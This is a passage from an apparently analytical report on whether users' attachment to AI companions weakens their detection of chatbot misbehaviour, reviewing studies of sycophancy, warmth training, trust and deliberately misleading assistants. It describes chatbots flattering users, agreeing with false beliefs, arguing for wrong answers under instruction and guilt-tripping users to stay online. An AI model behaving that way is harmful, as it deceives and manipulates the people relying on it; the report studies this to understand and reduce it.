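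Kubsch, who writes about people learning science with AI, argues that readers must also be inclined to act on a contradiction once the automatic check has detected it. Attachment could weaken that inclination even if it doesn't affect the check.

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he was not worried about AI persuasion, while admitting that he knew little about language models. His main reason was that people pay too little attention to most messages to be persuaded by even a brilliant one. This doesn't apply to companions. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites average use of more than an hour a day on Character.AI. Mercier also thinks that minds do change through repeated, meaningful discussion with someone the listener has no reason to distrust, and he found it hard to imagine anyone doing that at scale. A popular companion app does roughly that, so his account is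 much less reassuring about companions than about propaganda.

### Anxious attachment and lie detection

Some psychologists think that one style of attachment makes people better at detecting danger. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and abandonment in close relationships. In 2010 Tsachi Ein-Dor and colleagues proposed "social defense theory", the idea that these people act as sentinels for their group by noticing ambiguous signs of danger and warning the others. In a later experiment a room slowly filled with smoke, and the most anxious participants detected it and alerted their group more readily than the others.

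Ein-Dor and Adi Perry extended the idea to lies in three studies published in 2013. Lozano (2021) describes the first two in *Anxious to Detect Deceit?*. In one, 202 people watched seven clips of a conversation between two actresses, with subtle clues to whether the speaker was honest. Three clips contained a lie. In the other, 58 people watched ten clips of people telling a story about themselves, without such clues. Six of the stories were false. In both studies, people with higher attachment anxiety correctly identified more of the lies but were no better or worse at identifying the truths. For the third study, Ein-Dor and Perry followed 35 semi-professional poker players through a tournament. Jarrett (2013) reports in *Anxiously attached people are ace at poker and lie detection* that each extra point of attachment anxiety was associated with winning 448 more chips on average.

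Lozano argues that the result on truths counts against the theory, because a skilled judge should do better on truths as well. That criticism seems mistaken, since someone who catches more lies at the same false-alarm rate has a higher d′, as the invented user A did compared with user C. A bigger worry is that each participant judged only four honest clips, so a modest rise in false accusations would have been easy to miss.

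In *It takes an insecure liar to catch a liar*, Ein-Dor, Perry-Paldi and colleagues (2017) found more support for this view. They had 68 people play Bullshit, a card game in which players lay cards face down, announce their rank, and challenge anyone they suspect of lying. Each player's score was their correct challenges minus their false ones, and more anxious players scored higher. However, this score favors people who challenge often if most announcements are lies. The more anxious players were also better at cheating without getting caught, which complicates the poker result because anxious players may have won their chips by bluffing well.

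Other researchers have not replicated the effect. In a 2018 study by Wu and colleagues, which Lozano summarizes, 173 Chinese students listened to ten travel stories, half of them invented. When little money depended on accuracy, the more anxious students showed a stronger truth bias, and when more money was at stake, they were less accurate.

Lozano's own test is the most informative because it separates sensitivity from response bias. In it, 254 adults judged 20 one-minute videos, half of them lies. The more anxious participants were more likely to call a video a lie, whether or not it was one. People one standard deviation above the average in anxiety wrongly doubted 65% of the honest videos, against 59% for people one standard deviation below. Lozano's coefficients imply that the same groups correctly doubted about 65% and 57% of the lies. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore close to zero for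 both groups, and anxiety changed only how readily people made accusations.

This failed replication doesn't settle the matter. The average participant judged 9.9 of the 20 videos correctly, so the videos may have contained nothing that even a keen observer could use. Lozano also did not repeat the version with subtle clues, which is closer to the situation of a user who could catch a chatbot contradicting itself. The literature as a whole is inconsistent. When Lozano compared the effect sizes of five studies, about 83% of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance.

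All the experiments with clips and videos tested detection only on strangers. Attachment anxiety is a general style, and a person can score high on it without any bond to the speaker they are judging. An anxious user might suspect a companion sooner than others would, or might avoid the question for fear of losing the companion. If Lozano's result carries over to chatbots, such a user would catch more manipulation but also mistake more innocent messages for manipulation.

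### Users who know it is a pretence

Many users value their companion's words even though they say it has no feelings. On this view, if they know they are taking part in a fiction, their bond does not depend on a false belief, and there is no reason to expect it to impair their judgment.

Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with chatbots. They recruited mainly through the Chinese platform rednote, and most participants were young women. One participant called her companion "just a server sitting somewhere" but still felt butterflies when it asked about her day. Another knew that her chatbot could not keep its promises and scolded it for making them. A third sensed that what her companion said "might be deceptive", but it still moved her. Several companions had promised to wait for their users forever. The researchers write that users know an AI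 cannot physically wait but value the promise because it makes them feel special.

Pang and colleagues call this arrangement a "magic circle", a term from the historian Johan Huizinga's work on play. Inside the circle, users choose to act as though the relationship were real. Mercier's work also suggests why that might be harmless. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) argues that people hold most popular false beliefs only "reflectively", meaning the beliefs have little effect on what they do. For example, someone who reflectively believes that a companion loves them would not expect it to meet them at the airport.

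Some of what companions say does seem to affect users. One man in the study said that whenever he mentions going out with close female friends, his chatbot goes quiet and then says it hopes he won't forget about it. He feels guilty, "like I'm betraying her". People also cry at films they know are fiction, so his guilt alone doesn't show that he has forgotten the relationship is a pretence. Staying home because of the guilt would be stronger evidence.

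Keeping up the pretence also means choosing not to look too closely. One participant said, "If you constantly analyze the algorithm, you ruin the romance". This person may be perfectly able to spot manipulation but has a reason not to try. According to truth-default theory, people need some trigger before they suspect a lie, and a user who is keeping up the pretence has more or less agreed to ignore such triggers.

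Knowing that something is unreal can even make people more compliant. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter urged participants to give another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks. Mercier notes that the participants who suspected a setup were the most likely to continue to the strongest shock, perhaps because they saw no harm in it. A user who thinks "it's only a chatbot" could go along with a bad suggestion for the same reason. The analogy is loose, since a companion's advice can have real consequences even if its affection is pretend.

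The sense of pretence also appears weaker in longer relationships. Pang and colleagues asked participants whether their relationship was virtual, real, both, or virtual turning into real. In the published list of participants, 11 of the 17 people with less than ten months' experience called it simply virtual, compared with one of the 13 with ten months or more. This compares different people at a single time, so perhaps those who see the relationship as virtual tend to leave early. "Real" is also ambiguous. The participant who spoke of a server chose "both", and presumably meant that her feelings were real. But another participant asked the interviewers, "How can she be unreal?" about a companion who had promised to wait for him even if he married.

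The interviews document users' bonds with their companions and what they believe about them, but did not test whether users could spot a manipulative reply. Even users who fully understand that a companion only simulates a person are protected only from being deceived about what it is. That understanding doesn't help them judge whether the companion's advice about a medicine is right, or whether the company designed its goodbyes to keep them online.

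### Users who notice when a companion changes

Attached users may have read thousands of messages from the same companion. They know how it usually talks, so they should quickly notice unusual behavior. Two updates are the main evidence for this argument.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy also lost the feature, and some of them felt this as a romantic rejection. Pang and colleagues recount that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines, and that the backlash helped bring the feature back for existing users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users were fond of, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

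De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both said that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these are language markers, not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

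The posts show that many users care a great deal about a companion's manner. They are weaker evidence that users can detect a change, because both updates were easy to notice. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, and the other update made companions suddenly refuse erotic roleplay. A proper test would silently switch the model for a random half of users and count complaints in both halves. The complaint rate among users whose model stayed the same would be the false-alarm rate.

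Familiarity can also make people less careful. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites work by Brown and Gummerum in which adolescents and adults were unevenly vigilant toward AI, often depending on how familiar or neutral it seemed. This uneven vigilance can raise their trust in AI when they distrust the people they might otherwise ask. One participant interviewed by Pang and colleagues fits that description, having lost hope in human relationships after an ex-partner cheated.

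Familiarity lets even a very observant user compare a companion only with its own past. Suppose a companion used to respond to one goodbye in ten by pleading with its user to stay, and an update raises this to four in ten. At the old rate, a run of ten goodbyes would include four or more pleas only about 1% of the time, so someone who says goodnight every evening would have good grounds for suspicion within a couple of weeks. But if the companion has pleaded at four goodbyes in ten since the first day, the user has no change to notice and may come to think of the pleading as part of its personality. A company could also raise the rate so slowly that the user would see no difference from one week to the next.

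Users may also protest when a change makes a companion safer. If GPT-5 did flatter people less, it misbehaved less in that respect, yet the share of negative posts rose by 13 percentage points. Some posters may have missed GPT-4o even though they knew it flattered them, so their grief does not prove they had misjudged it. But a company or regulator that treated such protests as reports of misbehavior would draw the wrong conclusion.

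The Replika case is less clear. The restriction had a protective purpose, but Luka imposed it abruptly on adults who had built relationships around the feature. De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, but thinks its main risk is that it exposes users to whatever the company decides to do. Users who called the update a betrayal had a fair complaint about Luka, whether or not the restriction was justified.

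Their complaint was about the company, though, and attached users may be much more suspicious of the company than of the companion. One woman whom Pang and colleagues interviewed had feared losing her partner to "an invisible hand", meaning the platform and its regulators. She took comfort in the companion's assurance that nothing bad would come of it. She was alert, but the platform she distrusted also ran the software that wrote the reassurance. If the platform used that software to keep her subscribed, the message would come from the companion, which she didn't think to doubt.

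## The view that the chatbot matters more than the bond

Attached users could miss more misbehavior than other people without being any worse at noticing it. User A in the first section catches 70% of manipulative messages. If A's companion sends 20 such messages among 200, A misses six. If A instead talks to a general assistant that sends ten, A misses three. Researchers who compared companion users with assistant users, all as observant as A, would find that the companion users miss twice as many manipulative messages. They might well blame the bond, even though both groups catch the same share.

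People who hold this third view think others wrongly blame attachment for what chatbots do and for a weakness that almost everyone shares. Most of the evidence comes from people who had no bond with the chatbot they were using, so attachment cannot explain whatever they missed.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which about 930 people took advice. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time,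 half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows the share who switched to the language model's answer on the fifth question, a measure of compliance.

| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Adviser right so far | Right half the time | Wrong so far |
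|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Participant sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | Participant sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Participant sure, correct or not | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment was the hardest test for the assistant. Participants had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. People that sure of themselves would switch by chance only about 3% of the time. Yet among those who got no feedback, 48% gave up a correct answer to an assistant that had already been wrong four times in a row. (The 38% for the assistant with a perfect record is not reliably different.)

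Feedback made people warier of the bad assistant but also more easily swayed by the good one. An assistant whose first four answers had proved right persuaded 67% of people to abandon the correct answer on the fifth. A companion that has given sound advice for months could mislead a user in the same way, even one who has no attachment to it.

Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but only when they already felt sure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the assistant's answer did not depend on its record, and estimated how often people would switch to its answer at different levels of confidence. If refusing to switch counts as flagging the advice, people who were 90% confident flagged about 40% of the false answers and 23% of the true ones (d′ = 0.49). At 50% confidence, they flagged 18% and 17% (d′ = 0.04), which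 is almost pure guessing. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

In the second experiment, participants rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed all three equally. In the first experiment, people who had feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its final answer. An experimenter who looked only at their choices would have greatly underestimated how much they noticed.

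They were also unsure why the assistant was wrong. They rated an honest error and a deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely, although the assistant had in fact been instructed to mislead. A user who catches a companion in a falsehood may likewise excuse it as a glitch.

McCornack and Parks described trust that builds as two people grow closer, but trust in a chatbot seems to start high and fall only when people learn of its errors. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either a language model or another participant given the same instructions. People ended up agreeing with the language model in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. When adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, the adviser's answer prevailed 83% of the time if it came from the language model and 50% if it came from the human. If people trust a chatbot this much within minutes,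 a bond can add less to that trust.

Of the tactics the researchers looked for in the conversations, flattery was most strongly associated with success. The odds that a participant switched were 1.55 times as high when the assistant flattered them, and 2.49 times as high when it did so in its first message. This is only a correlation, and an assistant may flatter people who already seem likely to switch. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for the earlier GPT-4.5.

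The personal trait that protected participants most was need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking. People one standard deviation higher on it were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch. Self-rated expertise in the subject did not help. Feedback that let people learn about the assistant mattered much more than either trait. In the third experiment, it cut the influence of the assistant that was always wrong from 48% to 21%.

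The experiments still leave out much that matters for companions. Participants in the first three were psychology students, nobody was rewarded for correct answers, and each participant had only five short conversations with the assistant. Nobody measured attachment, which had little time to form.

### Friendlier models can give worse answers

Companies that want users to bond with a chatbot usually give it a warm manner. If training for warmth also makes a model less reliable, its attached users will get more bad advice for a reason unrelated to their judgment.

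Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to make the replies warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten conversations and compared the warm version with the original on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

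The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, 11 points when it stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when it contained both an emotion and a false belief. In the researchers' example, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

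Distress made the warm models' answers worse, but the gap did not change significantly when users expressed closeness to the model. Closeness and distress often go together, though. A person who is attached in Bowlby's sense turns to the companion for comfort when upset, and will therefore send more of the sad messages that warm models handle worst. Attachment could thus lead to bad advice without impairing the user's judgment.

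Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold versions mostly did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

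Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They retrained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection without changing the tone. These models got worse about as much as, or more than, models trained on warm versions of the conversations. The researchers attribute the decline to the mismatch between long, casual chats and short test questions.

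Both results could be right. Two of the three models that Shi and colleagues used are small, with 8 billion parameters, and small models may lose more from any retraining. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the cold-style check only on larger models. Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same three models on examples that matched the test tasks. One version of each model learned to be warm in every reply, and the other learned a tone that suited each task, such as firmness toward a user fishing for agreement. One test checked whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which is close to deception as this report defines it. The scores of the uniformly warm versions fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. The versions with a varied tone scored higher than the uniformly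 warm ones for all three models. These results suggest, more narrowly, that warmth in every reply reduces honesty somewhat, but a model can still comfort a grieving user and be blunt about a medicine.

The effect of a friendly character differs a great deal between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models playing more and less agreeable characters. Some became much more sycophantic in the agreeable role, while others showed no link or the reverse. Users can't tell from a companion's friendly manner whether it is more sycophantic as a result.

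All of these studies measured how much models misbehave in tests that didn't involve users. The results make it likely that people with warm companions get more bad advice, but they can't show how much of it those people would notice.

### Agreement that passes for good advice

Sycophancy is unusual among kinds of misbehavior because users often enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models disputes from a Reddit forum, using only those where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

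They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

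Participants in all three experiments rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Many mistook its agreement for fairness, calling it "objective", "fair" or "honest", and users who make that mistake have no reason to report the sycophancy.

Participants in these experiments who believed that a reply came from an AI also trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it changed their judgment just as much. A friendly, human-like tone did not affect their judgment either. However, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. This result fits the third view less well, because it shows that some attitudes toward a source do matter, and an attached user may well consider a companion objective.

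*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether users notice misbehavior. In the study, 24 novices tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. They did worse with the agreeable chatbot and held on to more of their mistaken beliefs. Yet in interviews afterwards 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two, and on average they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. The study is small, but its participants had no emotional reason to overlook anything. The agreeable chatbot behaved oddly only when they held a misconception, which they couldn't recognize at the time.

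People can also notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with them and prefer it for that reason. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In the first, participants said they valued emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second, people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives. They rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support and validation and about the same for practical advice. In the third, after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to feel understood by a friend, relative or partner.

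The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about questionable decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In the last study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They usually said it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

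Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them, and the ratings matched how the researchers had set it up. These users had noticed the behavior, but many did not judge it wrong. If that is common, teaching people to recognize a chatbot's agreement will do little unless they also learn how it can harm them.

The effects were no stronger among people with few social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. This supports the idea that nearly everyone shares the weakness, though the researchers did not test whether attachment to the chatbot changed the effects.

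The three-week study also shows how sycophancy could cause attachment, which could then be mistaken for the reason users miss the sycophancy. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Because feeling understood is part of becoming close to someone, sycophantic replies could make users attached and also give them more misbehavior to miss. A survey that linked strong bonds with missed sycophancy would fit that explanation as well as it fits the claim that bonds dull people's judgment.

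The headline results may overstate how much a single sycophantic conversation distorts judgment. Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. They found that one sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less, though these outcomes are not quite the same as feeling in the right.

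### Room to get worse

Defenders of the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence. Even if chatbots can mislead people who have just met them, a bond could still make people easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues themselves suggest that people who become emotionally attached to an AI system might be much more open to its influence.

Attachment could do the most damage when users already know the right answer, by making them give up what they know. For example, a user who is sure that a medicine is dangerous could let a trusted companion persuade them that it is safe. When participants knew the right answer, 52% of those without feedback and 79% of those with it resisted an assistant that had been wrong every time. When they were unsure, only 11% of those without feedback resisted, so a bond could hardly lower that further.

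The other part of the reply concerns feedback, the one thing that reliably made people stop following a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues explain that feedback is rare outside a laboratory because advice about money, diet or a career can take years to prove right or wrong, a job application can fail for many reasons, and nobody ever settles who was right in a personal dispute. Conversations with companions are largely about such questions. A user cannot check whether they should have forgiven a sister, or whether the companion's "I missed you" was meant to keep them online. Companion users are therefore mostly like the participants who received no feedback, whose reliance on a bad adviser did not fall as its errors accumulated.

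Friends could supply some of the missing feedback, but companion users tend to have fewer friends. Sycophancy may also make users less likely to ask the friends they have. In the third study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants were more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through when the conversation was sycophantic than when it was neutral.

This reply supports the first view less than it seems to, because a lack of feedback affects everyone who takes personal problems to a chatbot, attached or not. The lack of feedback is a reason to blame the bond only if attached users avoid feedback they could have had, for instance by keeping the conversations secret or not looking up what the companion told them. None of these experiments measured whether attached users do this.

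A study that compares attached users with unattached ones has to include falsehoods that participants know enough to reject. The two groups would look alike on questions where nearly everyone accepts the falsehood, whether or not attachment affects their judgment.

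## Does warmth make people accept wrong answers?

"Trust" can mean at least two things. Someone can trust a friend with a secret and still ignore that friend's tax advice. Psychologists call the willingness to confide in someone emotional trust, and the willingness to rely on what they say competent trust. An attached user presumably has a lot of emotional trust in a companion. That trust might lead the user to accept the companion's errors, or people might accept errors from any system they consider capable.

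If affection makes people accept wrong answers, they should accept more bad advice from a companion they love than from a blunt assistant that seems equally knowledgeable. But attached users run no special risk if the cause is perceived competence, unless their attachment also makes the companion seem more knowledgeable than it is.

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this question, and their results seem to conflict. All of them used short encounters, and most measured compliance or stated trust rather than whether people noticed anything wrong.

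### The same facts in a warmer tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot's answer appeared next to each question, and half of these answers were deliberately wrong. For example, when asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror, some participants saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw Asian elephants. The study randomly assigned participants to read either plain answers or the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, but here both versions made the same factual claims.

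The odds that a participant chose the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Someone who would have accepted half of the plain version's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm version's. The estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from slightly higher odds to almost four times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. They suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when other sources contradict it. But the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed significance. So a warm tone may make people more likely to accept whatever the chatbot tells them.

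That would be a change in response bias more than in sensitivity. Suppose someone rejects 50% of the plain chatbot's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. With the estimated effects of warmth, they would reject about 33% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones. Their sensitivity (d′) would stay at about 0.8, while their response bias (c) would rise from about 0.4 to 0.8. They would resemble the invented user B, who could still tell good messages from bad but had become reluctant to object.

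Participants with the warm chatbot were also not detectably less accurate. Warmth may have swayed some people who would have been wrong anyway, since those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong options.

Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked the answers, either. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. 82 of them consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Most participants explained that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the logs don't support this, since people were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. (The extension may have missed some pages, because participants could open a separate browser window to avoid it.)

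Checking websites didn't make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and they think participants often stopped as soon as one source agreed with the chatbot. Looking things up may therefore protect users less than they expect, whether or not they are attached to the chatbot.

### When the plain assistant persuades more

The same group got a different result with another task in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that faces worsening floods and plans to build a new barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an assistant that argued that the experts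 had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

Everyone received the same counterarguments, but the researchers varied how the assistant presented them. One version added greetings, praise and emojis. Another explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth reduced the average loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points, and adding only tailoring reduced it by about as much. The assistant with both was almost as persuasive as the one with neither, and the 3.6-point difference could easily be chance.

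None of this detectably changed people's decisions. Among participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% in each group rejected it after the chat. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it afterward. There was no group without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds just from being asked twice, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

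The budget question had no correct answer, so participants who changed their minds did not necessarily accept an error. Still, the experiment came close to manipulation as this report defines it, because the researchers told the assistant to argue against the experts without openly disagreeing with them, and did not tell participants. They also didn't ask whether anyone suspected this, so the experiment measured persuasion and compliance, but not how many participants noticed that the assistant was taking a side.

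Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations for the plain assistant's success. Praise and personal references may have made the other versions seem to be trying to persuade. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent in a formal matter. The analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. The experiment tested none of these explanations.

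Both experiments compared a friendly chatbot, labeled "neutral", with a very friendly one, labeled "warm". Current assistants are friendly by default, and participants rated even the neutral versions as fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7 in the quiz and 4.5 in the flood experiment. A cold chatbot might have had less influence than either version.

### Seeming clever and seeming to care

The best evidence for perceived competence comes from the experiment that Freire and colleagues cited, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). In it, 410 American adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each choice, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could switch to it. The answers actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so they were right about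 as often as the participants' own, roughly 62% of the time.

When the advice contradicted their answers, participants switched 58% of the time, but they were poor at judging when to switch. The published averages imply that they followed about 60% of correct advice and 57% of incorrect advice in these cases. With refusals to switch again counted as flags, their d′ was below 0.1, about the same as for Jones and colleagues' participants when those participants were unsure of their own answers. Participants were no less willing to switch in the second half of the quiz, though nobody had told them whether the advice was good.

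Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and for experience, such as happiness and fear. Freire and colleagues reported that people who saw it as more intelligent took its advice more, while those who saw it as having more feelings took its advice slightly less. Among people who thought it had almost no feelings, every 10 extra points for intelligence on a 100-point scale was associated with about 3 percentage points more switching.

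Following someone's advice might make a person think better of the adviser, which would also produce the correlation. This seems unlikely, because half the participants rated ChatGPT before the quiz and half afterwards, and both halves gave it similar ratings for intelligence. But other differences between people could explain the link. For example, people enthusiastic about technology might both rate ChatGPT as clever and enjoy using it.

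The flood experiment at first seems to support the same conclusion. Participants with higher competent trust in the assistant moved further from the experts' views and were more likely to reject the budget. Those with higher emotional trust moved less, as if this trust had protected them.

The apparent protection is probably misleading. The two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, at about 0.77, and the analysis estimated each one's effect with the other held constant. The published estimates imply that, ignoring the other factors in the model, either kind of trust on its own would have been almost unrelated to how far people moved. The difference between the two predicted persuasion, and the people who moved furthest respected the assistant more than they felt comfortable with it. Participants also reported their trust after making their decision, so some may have described the assistant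 as competent because they had just followed it.

In the quiz about animals and countries, the strongest predictor of rejecting the chatbot's answer was a belief that the question was too hard for it. This seems to be another judgment about competence, but it predicted rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants rated the difficulty only after answering, so someone who had just found a website that contradicted the chatbot would naturally conclude that the question had been too hard for it.

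These results make it likely that people follow chatbots they consider capable, and they give little reason to think that fondness alone has the same effect. They are less informative about the questions people bring to a companion. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health. A user who asks whether to forgive a sister, unlike one who asks for the population of Colombia, may believe that a good answer requires understanding how people feel. If so, a companion that seems to care would also seem competent to answer.

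The strong correlation between the two kinds of trust also suggests that people who feel comfortable with a chatbot mostly think it is capable too. If attachment makes a companion seem more capable, it could lead users to accept errors even though affection has no direct effect on their judgment. The flood experiment could not test this because neither warmth nor tailoring detectably raised either kind of trust.

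### A falsehood from a friendly chatbot

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tried to build rapport through conversation rather than emojis before the chatbot made an error. Participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot that asked about their day and their favorite dish and told them it liked Italian food best. Drew then repeated a health myth, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed it and made more small talk. One group then got a correction from Drew, another from a web page, and the third from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people and, judging by their statistics, analyzed 102.

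The corrections worked about equally well, lowering belief in the myth by 2.6 to 3 points on a seven-point scale. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 if it had corrected itself and at about 4.8 if someone else had. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged, but their results show only that it is less damaging than correction by someone else. To show that it does no damage, they would have needed trust ratings from before the error or a group that saw no error.

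Closeness mattered in one group. When Drew corrected itself, participants who felt they had confided more in it changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). When the correction came from the web page or Dr. Kerry, there was no such link. (Sen and Lee also report a model that explains 82.5% of the variation among the people whom Drew corrected, but the figures appear to come from a regression without a constant term, which inflates that percentage.)

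They interpret this as evidence that rapport makes a correction more effective if the same chatbot delivers it. That may be right, but participants filled in the questionnaire about their relationship with Drew after the correction. Those whom Drew had just convinced had a new reason to feel close to it, unlike those convinced by a web page. The correlation could therefore appear even if closeness did not make the correction more persuasive.

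The experiment can't show whether rapport made people believe the myth in the first place, because every group had the small talk. The results weakly suggest that it didn't. In all three groups, people who had believed the myth most strongly changed their belief the most. If closer users had believed it more readily, they should therefore have changed their belief more in every group, but they did so in only one. However, closer users might also have resisted an outsider's correction, which would have hidden the effect.

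Some participants reinterpreted Drew's friendliness once they learned of the error. One wrote that Drew had seemed credible, but "that was probably because he was so pleasant". Another felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". The researchers had in fact planned both the friendly conversation and the falsehood. When Drew corrected its own error, several participants praised its honesty, although the researchers had planned the correction too. A company could similarly have a companion admit to small errors so that it seems honest about larger matters.

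These comments show that people can recognize friendliness as a possible tactic after someone points out the falsehood, but not that anyone would have recognized it without help.

### What outsiders think of endearments

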